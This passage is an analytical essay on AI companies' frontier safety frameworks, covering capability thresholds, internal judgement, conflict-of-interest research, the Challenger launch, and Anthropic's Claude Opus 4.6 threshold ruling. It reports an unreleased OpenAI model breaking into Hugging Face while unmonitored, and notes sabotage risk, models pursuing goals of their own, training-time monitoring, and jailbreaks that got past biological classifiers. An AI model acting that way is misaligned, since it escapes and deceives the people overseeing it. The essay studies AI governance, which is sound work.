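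According to Zinner, Anthropic stated on 10 November, in a filing for its stock market flotation, that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had published a system card (a report on a single model's abilities and safety) for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements can both be true, but they leave it unclear what the policy now requires. Mandatory external review depends on whether a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, and a finding about future models does not necessarily mean that any current model has crossed it. Anthropic said that it was still evaluating the implications.

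Anthropic also clarified the definition in April and revised it in July, when it decided that a constant rate of progress would not count even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Setting a numerical threshold evidently did not settle what the company was trying to measure, and Anthropic acknowledges in the policy's changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

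### OpenAI's framework, and what it leaves out

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each risk it tracks. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) describes the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if, without human involvement, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target given only a high-level goal.

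Somebody has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well defended they must be. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a model called Astra might meet the threshold. Two weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra did. The framework did not specify in advance which results would settle the question.

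After a Critical finding, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, whatever its plans for release, and must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. But OpenAI decides what meets that standard, so it can end the halt by finishing its own specification. In late October it released GPT-6.1 Terra, which also meets the Critical threshold, to all its Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users. According to Help Net Security, Terra kept the protections that OpenAI had built for Astra. Those protections may well be good, but the framework contains no fixed measure that an outsider could compare them with.

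Inside the company, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the leadership decides, and the board's safety committee can overrule the decision. The lines of authority are much clearer than the criteria each of them should apply.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI has admitted its framework, most of which dates from December 2023, doesn't fit the systems it now builds. The rewrite followed the Astra finding and an incident in July in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

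Some of the most exact requirements of 2026 came from announcements outside the frameworks. OpenAI made continuous monitoring mandatory when it trains its most capable models by reinforcement learning, which teaches a model through rewards. The monitoring samples every token (the units of text a model processes) and adds about 20 per cent to the computing required. OpenAI wants it to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. In November OpenAI said that it believed frontier training should have no live internet access, and that a model needed a safety review before each new stage of training or deployment.

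Anthropic will similarly wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days in the blog post announcing the wait. The waiting period does not appear in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes such voluntary actions as first steps that Anthropic hopes to formalise over time. The rule is very easy to apply, but until it is formalised, it has none of the policy's procedure for amendments, such as board approval and a public changelog.

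### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". For misuse, a model reaches one roughly when it would help people enough to increase the expected severe harm. Staff then prepare a safety case, which an internal governance body must find adequate before an external launch. The framework recommends security levels for different capabilities, but leaves that body to decide what "adequate" means.

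xAI's framework is less typical. It names public benchmarks and attaches numbers to some of them. One criterion for deployment is a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure will contradict the answers it otherwise gives. A model that lied in 49 per cent of the tests would therefore pass. For questions about chemical and biological weapons that the model is supposed to refuse, the limit is stricter, at fewer than one answer in twenty. These criteria are as precise as anyone could want, but they show that a precise threshold can also be a lax one.

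Under Meta's first framework, from February 2025 and since updated, the company would stop development if a model "uniquely" enabled someone to carry out one of a list of catastrophic scenarios. Meta could argue that its model did not uniquely enable an attack if the attackers could get the same help from a competitor's model.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) | xAI (August 2025) |
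|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wording of thresholds** | Mostly qualitative; a doubled pace of progress for automated research | Qualitative, at two levels | Qualitative, based on added severe harm | Partly numerical, using benchmark scores |
| **Tests and safeguards** | Existing safeguards are the minimum for weapons; choice of tests left open | Types of safeguard described; Critical standard left for OpenAI to specify | Recommended security levels; choice of tests left open | Named benchmarks; safeguards described generally |
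| **Final decision** | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, subject to the board's safety committee | Internal governance bodies | Company staff, with a "risk owner" for each risk |
| **Publication** | Redacted Risk Report every three to six months | Summary of test results with major releases | Aims to inform governments of serious unmitigated risks | Intends to publish some information, with redactions |
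| **Outside review** | Required in some cases, or if the Trust asks; yearly check on procedure | When OpenAI thinks it warranted | When Google thinks it appropriate | When xAI chooses |
| **Amendment** | Board approves after consulting the Trust | OpenAI decides | Google decides | xAI decides |

### What 65 criteria found

Stelling and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed comparison in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scoring the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. Working with SaferAI, a French non-profit, they based the criteria on risk management principles from safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses, evaluates and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process.

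The companies' scores ran from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would still have scored only 52 per cent, which suggests that copying the leader is not enough. Almost all the companies failed to state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate or to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, and they lacked a systematic way to look for unforeseen risks.

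These scores predate Anthropic's rewrite, so Anthropic's score is for a policy it has since replaced. They also grade only documents, so a company could raise its score by writing a better framework and then ignoring it, or score badly while taking precautions it never published. The scores also depend on the weights chosen. A critic who cares mostly about whether outsiders can enforce a framework might rank the companies differently from one who wants a thorough search for unknown risks.

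The gap over risk tolerance probably matters most for the choice between rules and judgement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes the absence of explicit quantitative risk thresholds. Unlike a capability threshold, a risk threshold would limit the probability of the harm itself, for example to one in 100,000 a year for an accident or attack that kills a thousand people. When aviation regulators certify airliners, they similarly expect, by convention, that a failure that would destroy the aircraft will occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

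AI companies have a reasonable excuse for not stating a risk tolerance. Aircraft engineers can combine the known failure rates of components, but nobody has a comparable record for catastrophes caused by AI. An estimate of one in 100,000 might be little more than a guess, probably made by the company that wanted to release the model. Even so, a stated tolerance would oblige the company to say how much danger it was prepared to impose on everyone else. At present a reader can learn that Anthropic considers a risk low, but not how high it would have to be before the company changed its mind.

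### Where the rules stop

Most of the numbers in Anthropic's policy concern paperwork and access. Reports are due every three to six months, the information in them may be at most 30 days old on publication, and at least 200 employees must receive the unredacted version. An outsider can check whether the reports come out on schedule. The most important questions for a release are whether an argument is strong and whether the benefits justify a risk, and the chief executive and one senior colleague normally decide both.

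OpenAI's framework sets rules for how a decision moves through the company and requires safeguards once a model is classed as High or Critical. It leaves to judgement whether a model belongs in either category and whether the safeguards are good enough. Google DeepMind's framework is split in much the same way, since it requires a review before launch but uses an open-ended test of adequacy. xAI's is closer to the reverse. It has numerical criteria for accepting some risks but is loose about who must review the results and what the company must publish.

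About once a year, Anthropic must commission a third party to assess whether it followed its policy's main procedures. The policy limits that review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so Anthropic could pass with a report that was on time but reached the wrong conclusion about a dangerous model.

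## Do fixed rules become rigid and distort safety work?

Anthropic's framework used to leave less to judgement. The 2023 version specified how often the company would test its models, how much margin the tests would allow and when it would have to stop training. Anthropic has since loosened or dropped most of these rules, citing its experience.

The fullest defence of the change is Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy. He thinks some of the old commitments made the company's safety work worse. He saw their effects firsthand, but he isn't neutral, since he was defending his own project and is married to Anthropic's president.

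### The case against fixing commitments early

His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can foresee the development of AI well enough to know which precautions will matter most in a few years, so some rules written now will demand the wrong thing.
2. Such a rule does harm. It takes up the time of the people who care most about safety, or it leads staff to satisfy its wording and forget its purpose.
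3. Changing the rule is slow and costs the company credibility, so it stays in force long after people inside can see the problem.
4. A company should therefore bind itself firmly only where it is confident that the commitment will still make sense later.

Karnofsky accepts that a well-chosen rule makes it harder to do the wrong thing, and he thinks it fair to worry that vague policies leave room for motivated reasoning. But he wants the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain". If a precaution is very burdensome and makes people only slightly safer, he expects a backlash against safety work in general.

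Nearly everyone agrees that AI is difficult to foresee. In 2023 Anthropic left its higher safety levels undefined because, it wrote, definitions of all the future levels "would almost certainly not stand the test of time". The argument depends much more on how much harm the ill-fitting rules did and how hard they were to change.

### The requirements Anthropic missed in its first year

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed its own policy. It reported three lapses besides the tests it finished three days late.

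The most instructive case concerned a safety margin. Anthropic had promised to test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in technique. The tests were supposed to give a warning once a model reached one-sixth of the dangerous level. If a model would become dangerous at 60 units of effective compute, the warning should come at 10. A model tested at just under 10 would produce no warning, but its next test would come by 40, so the company would still find out before 60.

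In one domain, the rule required something that was not scientifically possible. Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish this margin because, it explained, existing techniques could not predict one with confidence. It had relied instead on observation and rough predictions.

The number was still useful. Because the policy specified a factor of six, Anthropic had to admit that it couldn't measure one. If the policy had promised only "an adequate margin", that inability might never have become known.

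The policy had also listed placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could act autonomously. In a mild case of a rule going out of date, Anthropic's staff replaced them with tasks they considered better, without first amending the policy. The policy's wording left it unclear whether they had to amend it first.

The remaining lapse had little to do with rigidity. The 2023 policy set a sensible, loosely worded requirement that tests come close to the best techniques the company knew. Staff fell short of it when they left basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities out of some tests, such as asking it to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.

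Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of its compliance. The evidence for better tracking seems at least as strong as the evidence for more flexibility. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk, partly because the tests still showed that its models were sufficiently far from the thresholds. This was probably true of the 2024 models, but the company was relying on the same tests that had left out techniques and used an unproven margin.

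### When tests cannot settle the question

Rules that depend on a capability threshold have a more serious problem if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic describes being in a "zone of ambiguity" over biological weapons. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests doesn't show that a model could help a novice make a pathogen, so Anthropic couldn't argue strongly that the risk was high either.

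Anthropic looked for better evidence by supporting an extensive study in a real laboratory, which Karnofsky describes as a well-resourced randomised controlled trial, but the results were also ambiguous. Such studies take so long that developers have more powerful models by the time the results arrive, and a reassuring result about the old model is weak evidence about the new one.

The old policy dealt with this by requiring stronger safeguards if a model reached the threshold or if the company had not yet established that the model was sufficiently far below it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated the ASL-3 safeguards without having decided whether the model needed them. It kept the option of removing them if further tests showed they were unnecessary. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was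 high.

So a rule can still work when its threshold is ambiguous, as long as it puts the burden of proof on the company. This worked for ASL-3 because the safeguards were manageable for Anthropic. The same default would be far harder to bear if it required a pause of several years.

Provisional findings can also create a loophole, because a company could use one to postpone any duty that applies only after a definite finding. A reader of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was unsure how Anthropic distinguished a model that had reached ASL-3 from one it only treated as if it had, and wondered whether this distinction meant that the company had not technically broken an earlier commitment.

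Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act. The ambiguity did more damage to this hope, because an announcement that a model might or might not be dangerous is unlikely to persuade anyone who is already reluctant.

### The pressure not to find danger

Wishful thinking can also do the most harm when evidence is ambiguous. Under the old policy, people generally understood the levels above ASL-3 to require protection against state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that within two years they would build models that needed this protection. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have it ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it almost as drastically. Anthropic cites a report in which RAND, a research institute, judged the highest level of security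 for model weights "currently not possible".

Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have severely damaged the company. Karnofsky reports "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he felt the pressure himself.

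His account is believable, partly because it reflects badly on his employer. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the pressure changed any finding. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out had become increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, as it had promised when it released the previous model. Evidently it was willing to take on a fairly undemanding duty without a finding that required it.

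Karnofsky's remedy is to attach fewer consequences to the finding. A Risk Report only has to describe the level of risk, whatever it is, so the people writing it have less reason to distort it.

One reader of Karnofsky's post drew the opposite lesson from the pressure he described. If the prospect of a pause tempts a company to understate the danger, the reader argued, its ability to govern itself is in doubt, and removing the pause leaves it free to release very unsafe models. Karnofsky replied that he had meant psychological pressure, like people's reluctance to admit they were wrong, and that feeling it doesn't imply a failure of governance. This reply is inadequate, because people set up systems of governance largely to protect decisions from such pressures, whether they come from an executive or from the staff's own hopes.

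### What the ASL-3 standard achieved

Karnofsky also supplies the best evidence in favour of the old approach. The ASL-3 standard obliged Anthropic to make it hard for users to get help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic responded mainly with classifiers, separate AI systems that read users' requests and the model's answers in real time and block a narrow class of dangerous content. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company started work on the standard even though its latest model at the time did not require it. The rule therefore changed what people did before it formally applied.

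Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks (tricks for getting around safeguards) without something very like the policy. The company had to build the classifiers, integrate them into its products, and keep them fast and cheap. It also had to deal with customers whose harmless questions the classifiers had blocked, decide who should get an exemption, and make sure that partners selling access to the models ran the same protections. This work involved engineers and other staff, many of whom had other priorities. A public commitment backed by the leadership gave them a common goal, and the Responsible Scaling Officer coordinated them.

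How much protection this provided is less certain. In the discussion below Karnofsky's post, a critic guessed that anyone could jailbreak any model on a particular question in roughly ten hours. Others pointed out that the critic's example involved a chemical weapon outside the scope of the safeguards at the time. One of the people behind that example then said that they had later got past the biological filters as well, with about 40 hours of work, and that the weakness had since been patched. The classifiers are an obstacle, but one skilled person could perhaps get past them with a week's work. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result justified the effort.

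The record on security is more mixed. Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to model weights. It also limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are very large files, this limit gives the company time to notice a theft. For example, if a model's weights took up a terabyte and the limit were one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than eleven days to copy them.

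Karnofsky considers these limits a reasonable bet and thinks the standard led Anthropic to expand its security work. But he worries that the emphasis on model weights may have caused Anthropic to neglect duller improvements that would have protected it against many kinds of attack. This is his clearest example of a commitment diverting effort, though he offers it only as a possibility.

Anthropic's staff also disagreed about what the security standard meant, which more precise wording would have prevented. Some thought the standard covered theft by sophisticated technical employees with authorised access to the weights, and others did not. Karnofsky thinks that Anthropic could not realistically have met the stricter reading in the time available, and that it would probably have met the weaker one without the limits on outgoing data.

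### Were the rules too precise or too demanding?

From this experience Karnofsky concludes that a commitment motivates people best when its target is ambitious but achievable. He compares it to running five kilometres, where he runs faster when aiming for his personal best than for the world record. His own examples suggest that precision was not the main problem.

| Target | Was it clear? | Could Anthropic meet it? | Effect, according to Karnofsky |
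|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 protection against jailbreaks | Fairly | Yes, with effort | Departments worked together on something they would otherwise have neglected |
| ASL-3 security | Staff read it in two ways | Only on the weaker reading | More security work, possibly on the wrong things |
| Safeguards above ASL-3 | Mostly undefined | Not without pausing or slowing drastically | Little focus, and pressure on risk assessments |

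The worst distortion came from the vaguest target. Three cases from one company can't show whether vagueness or difficulty was to blame, because the vaguer targets were also harder to meet. But the cases give little support to the idea that codified rules distort safety work. Karnofsky says the goals in Anthropic's new Roadmap are more specific than the ones they replaced. He also weakened the penalty for missing them.

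The difficulty was also partly foreseeable. Karnofsky admits that he already doubted whether a company could protect its weights from states if powerful AI arrived soon. He supported the goal anyway, because he expected companies to object to anything unachievable and thought a shared aim would be a good start. A critic in the discussion reports having repeatedly told Anthropic's employees that the goal was out of reach. So this commitment went wrong largely because its supporters set aside a doubt they already had, and better AI forecasting would not have helped much.

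Achievable targets depend on what a company can do rather than on how much danger it creates, so a company can meet all of them and still release a model that nobody should release. It also has a reason to choose easy targets. By 2 April 2026, less than six weeks after publishing its Roadmap, Anthropic had completed two of the Roadmap's goals, which were to launch some security research projects and to write an internal report. Both may be worthwhile, but neither looks very ambitious, and Anthropic replaced the first with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

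Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure and defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

### How hard is it to change a rule?

Karnofsky began pushing for the new policy in February 2025, and it took a year. He rejects the idea that Anthropic can revise its commitments whenever it likes. He thinks outsiders had come to treat the policy as a "sacred cow" and to see any loosening as dishonourable. (Some of them thought Anthropic had promised to stop, which is a separate dispute.) He would like critics to judge each change on its merits, and he wants revisions to meet some friction, but less than he did.

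A year is a long time in AI, and Karnofsky says the old policy was distorting Anthropic's work every day. But he was trying to remove the policy's central commitment. Anthropic has made smaller changes much more easily. On 14 May 2025 it rewrote a footnote to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard, and it activated the standard later that month. If large changes take a year and small ones go through easily, the policy is roughly as hard to change as a supporter of rules would want.

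The 2023 policy included a procedure for correcting faulty rules. If a test indicated danger and the required safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training and analyse the risk. If it found after this analysis that the test was too conservative, it could write a better one, amend the policy and resume training.

The company could handle other amendments similarly, by publishing the new wording and its reasons some weeks in advance and obeying the old rule in the meantime. The footnote of May 2025 came so close to the activation of the standard that outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had corrected an unrealistic requirement or fitted the requirement to the security it already had.

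In Karnofsky's experience, having to give reasons has worked at Anthropic. The company published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025, and when someone later suggested relaxing a classifier or granting an exemption, colleagues would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. He liked this because it discouraged changes that increased risk without forbidding them.

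### The same pressure without a rule

Dropping a rule doesn't remove the incentive to get around it. If Anthropic's leaders decide case by case whether a model's benefits justify its risks, refusing still delays a product. Under the old policy, that pressure could affect the answer to one question, whether a model had crossed a threshold, and a critic could examine the evidence for that answer. When leaders weigh many considerations, the same pressure can influence how they judge any of them, and it is harder to detect.

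Anthropic concedes part of this in its current policy. It says flexibility creates a challenge because developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers have to make a case for safety and whether the case is adequate.

Karnofsky agrees that society can't leave the matter to the companies. For now, he relies on employees who take the policy seriously and on outsiders who compare the companies' reports. He acknowledges that the freedom that lets a company do the right thing also lets it do nothing. A less committed company that copied Anthropic's policy would have to publish a Risk Report and a Roadmap, but the text wouldn't require either to be good.

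## Does judgement favour the company that exercises it?

A company that judges its own models has a financial interest in finding them safe, because it can then sell them without delaying the release or paying for more safeguards. This would matter less if the evidence were clear, because even a greedy company couldn't easily deny it. But evidence about dangerous capabilities is often ambiguous, so a sincere person can weigh it carefully and still reach the conclusion that suits her.

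Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, describe a doctor who isn't sure which treatment is best, honestly asks herself, and concludes that it is the one that pays better. They think she is more typical than the corrupt doctor of the popular picture, who knows which treatment is best for the patient but prescribes another for the money. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this process "moral seduction" and use it to explain why professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

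Penalties for fraud may deter lying, but they have little effect on someone who believes her own conclusion. Good intentions don't do much to prevent biased judgement either, so critics can accept that a company's staff care about safety and still distrust their conclusions.

### How taking a side changes what people see

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a series of experiments on this kind of bias. In the main one, pairs of students bargained over a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One student played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and both read the same testimony. Before bargaining, each guessed what a real judge had awarded, with a bonus for guessing accurately. The plaintiffs' guesses were about $14,500 higher on average than the defendants', and pairs whose guesses were further apart were less likely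 to settle.

The researchers then changed when the students learned their roles. Among pairs who knew their roles before reading the testimony, 28 per cent failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent of those who learned their roles afterwards. The bias seems to arise as people read the evidence and give more weight to whatever helps their side. An AI evaluator who knows which result her employer wants before she opens the test transcripts is in the same position as the students who knew their roles first.

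Babcock and Loewenstein found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. They asked teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which nearby districts were comparable to their own, and the unions named districts with higher salaries.

In the same research, failures to settle fell from 35 per cent to 4 per cent when students had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Telling them about the bias did not help, because they assumed that it affected their opponents.

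### Auditors and hired advisers

Professionals have standards to uphold that students in a mock lawsuit do not. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. Each read five difficult cases in which a company proposed a way of presenting its accounts and the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half the auditors were told that the company had hired them, and the other half that they worked for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, and those working for the investor 21 per cent.

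This is a modest difference, roughly one extra approval in every twelve decisions. The auditors' own views of the correct figures differed in the same direction, but not by a statistically significant amount. However, the manipulation was very weak, since nobody had actually hired these auditors. They also had reason to be careful, because they had recently left Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after auditing Enron, and had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias".

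In a second experiment, 112 members of the public played buyers and sellers of a company, and the agents who advised them. After advising their clients, the agents gave the experimenter a private valuation and earned a bonus if it was close to an expert panel's valuation, which was $14 million. Despite this incentive to be objective, the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

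Moore and colleagues had predicted that agents with more money at stake would be more biased, and in a third experiment that agents who knew their clients personally would be. Neither prediction held, although the basic bias appeared again. Agents on a fixed fee leaned towards their clients too. If this carries over to AI companies, taking away evaluators' shares or bonuses wouldn't be enough to make them impartial, because working for one side may be sufficient. (The bonus for accuracy was only $3, so the experiment can't show what a large reward for accuracy would do.)

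### Owning up to the conflict

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse, even though disclosure is meant to help people allow for the conflict. They had 147 students estimate the value of jars of coins. Some acted as advisers and could examine the jars closely, while the others saw them briefly from a distance and relied on the advice.

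| Advisers' situation | Average advice | Amount above the adviser's own private estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Paid when the other student was accurate | $16.48 | $0.82 |
| Paid when the other student guessed high, and this was hidden | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| Paid when the other student guessed high, and this was disclosed | $24.16 | $7.10 |

The jars were worth $18.16 on average. Students who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but by less than the advisers had added, so the students' errors grew. Cain and colleagues suggest that some advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected. Others may have felt free to exaggerate because they had given fair warning, an effect psychologists call moral licensing.

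Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, repeats the result with 261 people estimating the prices of houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers paid for high guesses suggested about $236,000 when their conflict of interest was hidden and $255,000 when it was disclosed. Each adviser kept the same partner throughout, so concern for their reputation was not enough to stop them exaggerating.

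People in these experiments mostly knew they were exaggerating, which is closer to bad faith than anything the auditors did. In the coin experiment, the advisers' private estimates barely differed between the three groups, so the advisers seem to have known that their advice was too high.

In later experiments, disclosure did reduce bias when advisers could build a reputation, when the people they advised could punish them, or when a professional norm required them to put clients first. Cain and Banker object that the advisers in these experiments were telling obvious lies. In one experiment, an investor only had to ask for a bad adviser to be punished automatically, which is much easier than proving that a sincere doctor was biased. Cain is defending his own earlier findings, but the objection is reasonable. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran another version with coin jars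 and again found that mandatory disclosure could make matters worse, though they thought it might be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Researchers have also failed to replicate some well-known results on moral licensing in other settings, so the exaggeration is better established than moral licensing as its explanation.

AI companies obviously profit from releasing models. The risk is that a company will treat candour as a substitute for caution and publish a frank account of its doubts alongside a decision it would have made anyway. The experiments in which disclosure worked suggest that candour does more good when someone can detect bad advice and punish it.

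### Which audiences make people think harder

Defenders of judgement usually want companies to give reasons as well as disclose their interests. In 1999 the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research on people who expect to have to justify themselves, and found that only some kinds of accountability make them think more carefully.

People who know what their audience wants to hear tend to shift their stated views towards it. In one of Tetlock's earlier experiments, students who expected to defend their political views to a liberal gave more liberal opinions, and those who expected a conservative gave more conservative ones. Students who didn't know the other person's views considered more sides of the question. People who learn only after committing to a decision that they must justify it mostly look for arguments in its favour.

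According to Lerner and Tetlock, accountability works best when people know, before they form an opinion, that they will answer to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also care about accuracy and about how people reached their decision, and have a legitimate reason for asking.

An employee who writes a safety assessment for her chief executive can probably guess the preferences of the person she is accountable to. Writing a public report after a decision encourages her to defend that decision. Having an outside reviewer ask how the company reached its view, before the decision is made, is much closer to what researchers recommend. A duty to give reasons can discipline judgement, but a company that chooses the audience and the timing can easily get the kind of accountability that makes people more biased.

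### The Challenger launch

Companies decide in groups, with procedures and reviews that no laboratory experiment reproduces. The best-known study of how such a group can go wrong is sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, after the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets failed in cold weather.

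Engineers had first found damage to an O-ring, which the design did not allow for, on the shuttle's second flight in 1981. They analysed it and concluded there was still a margin of safety, and the flights continued. When later flights came back with more damage, they widened the range they considered acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Each decision rested on technical analysis and looked reasonable next to the one before, but together they led NASA to accept a level of damage that its engineers would have rejected at the outset.

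On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in temperatures far below those of any earlier launch. NASA's managers challenged their data. Thiokol's managers then talked in private and withdrew the objection.

Vaughan had expected to find that managers broke safety rules to keep to the schedule, but she concluded that they had largely followed NASA's procedures. These required quantitative evidence, and the engineers had only incomplete data and a strong suspicion. Her account is therefore awkward for both sides of the argument about AI frameworks. Experts' judgement drifted over several years, but on the night before the launch, the experts who were right lost the argument partly because of a rigid idea of what counted as evidence.

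Some people doubt that the managers acted in good faith. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who opposed the launch, blamed them for overruling the engineers to please an important customer. He also complained that NASA had reversed the burden of proof by making engineers show that a launch would be unsafe. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the official inquiry, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. He suspected that managers either wanted to reassure the people who paid for the programme or had lost touch with their engineers.

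These readings are partly compatible, since commercial pressure can shape what people come to regard as normal. But Vaughan's explanation shares a weakness with other studies that start from a disaster. The Challenger case shows that gradually accepting departures from a design can be fatal, but not how often it is. Engineers often accept small departures after analysing them, usually without harm.

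A formal rule does not protect people from pressure if they can waive it themselves. In 1985 NASA placed a constraint on further launches because of the O-rings, but the manager responsible waived it for every flight up to the Challenger disaster.

### How Anthropic ruled out a threshold for Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", which was the relevant threshold at the time. One team tested the model and wrote a report, another criticised the report, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive made the decision.

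Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the automated tests could no longer settle the question, because Opus 4.6 had reached most of the scores below which Anthropic could safely rule the threshold out. In one test, Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to make a piece of code run 300 times faster. Opus 4.6, using an experimental set of tools, made it run 427 times faster.

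The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether, with three months of work on tools and prompting, the model would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it.

Anthropic then contacted the five who had said yes or likely. Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with help. Some had been thinking of an easier threshold, and others had become more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic then counted all five as no and reported the result as 0 out of 16.

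Checking odd answers is good practice, and Anthropic disclosed what it had done. But it describes no similar follow-up with the eleven people whose answers supported release, some of whom might also have misunderstood the question or changed their minds. People commonly examine unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence, and they can do this without meaning to deceive.

Other choices also made it easier to conclude that the model had not reached the threshold. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of Anthropic's models, while this one deliberately included people from a wider range of jobs, who reported smaller gains in productivity. Anthropic had a sensible reason for the change, since heavy users might do work that is unusually easy to automate. Anthropic also didn't set a figure in advance for how many positive answers would count against the model.

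Anthropic revised a biology threshold in the same direction. In one trial, experts wrote a protocol for reconstructing a virus with the model's help, and graders counted critical errors out of 18. Anthropic had said that an average below 4.5 would be an important sign of danger. After consulting experts, it lowered the figure to 1.8, which makes the threshold harder to reach. People using the previous model had averaged 5.6 errors, fairly close to the old figure. Those using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, above both figures, so the change did not affect the outcome this time.

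None of this proves that Anthropic reached the wrong answer or that bias explains its choices. The company also had less to gain from a favourable finding than it might seem. It already had the security measures that crossing the threshold would require, and it published its sabotage risk report regardless of the finding, to avoid depending on what it called "difficult and subjective assessments". In that report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of the model's actions contributing to a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible".

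### What outsiders made of it

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the overall conclusion about risk but did not think the survey would reliably catch worrying new capabilities. It found that "0 of 16" somewhat overstated the result, and that contacting only those who had answered positively might have pressured them to change their answers. It classed this as a minor issue, but one of its two main objections was the lack of convincing evidence about the limits of the model's abilities. It recommended more rigorous tests, which it thought were still feasible.

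METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic could not have had this evidence when it decided to release the model, so the review supports the conclusion about risk better than it supports the decision.

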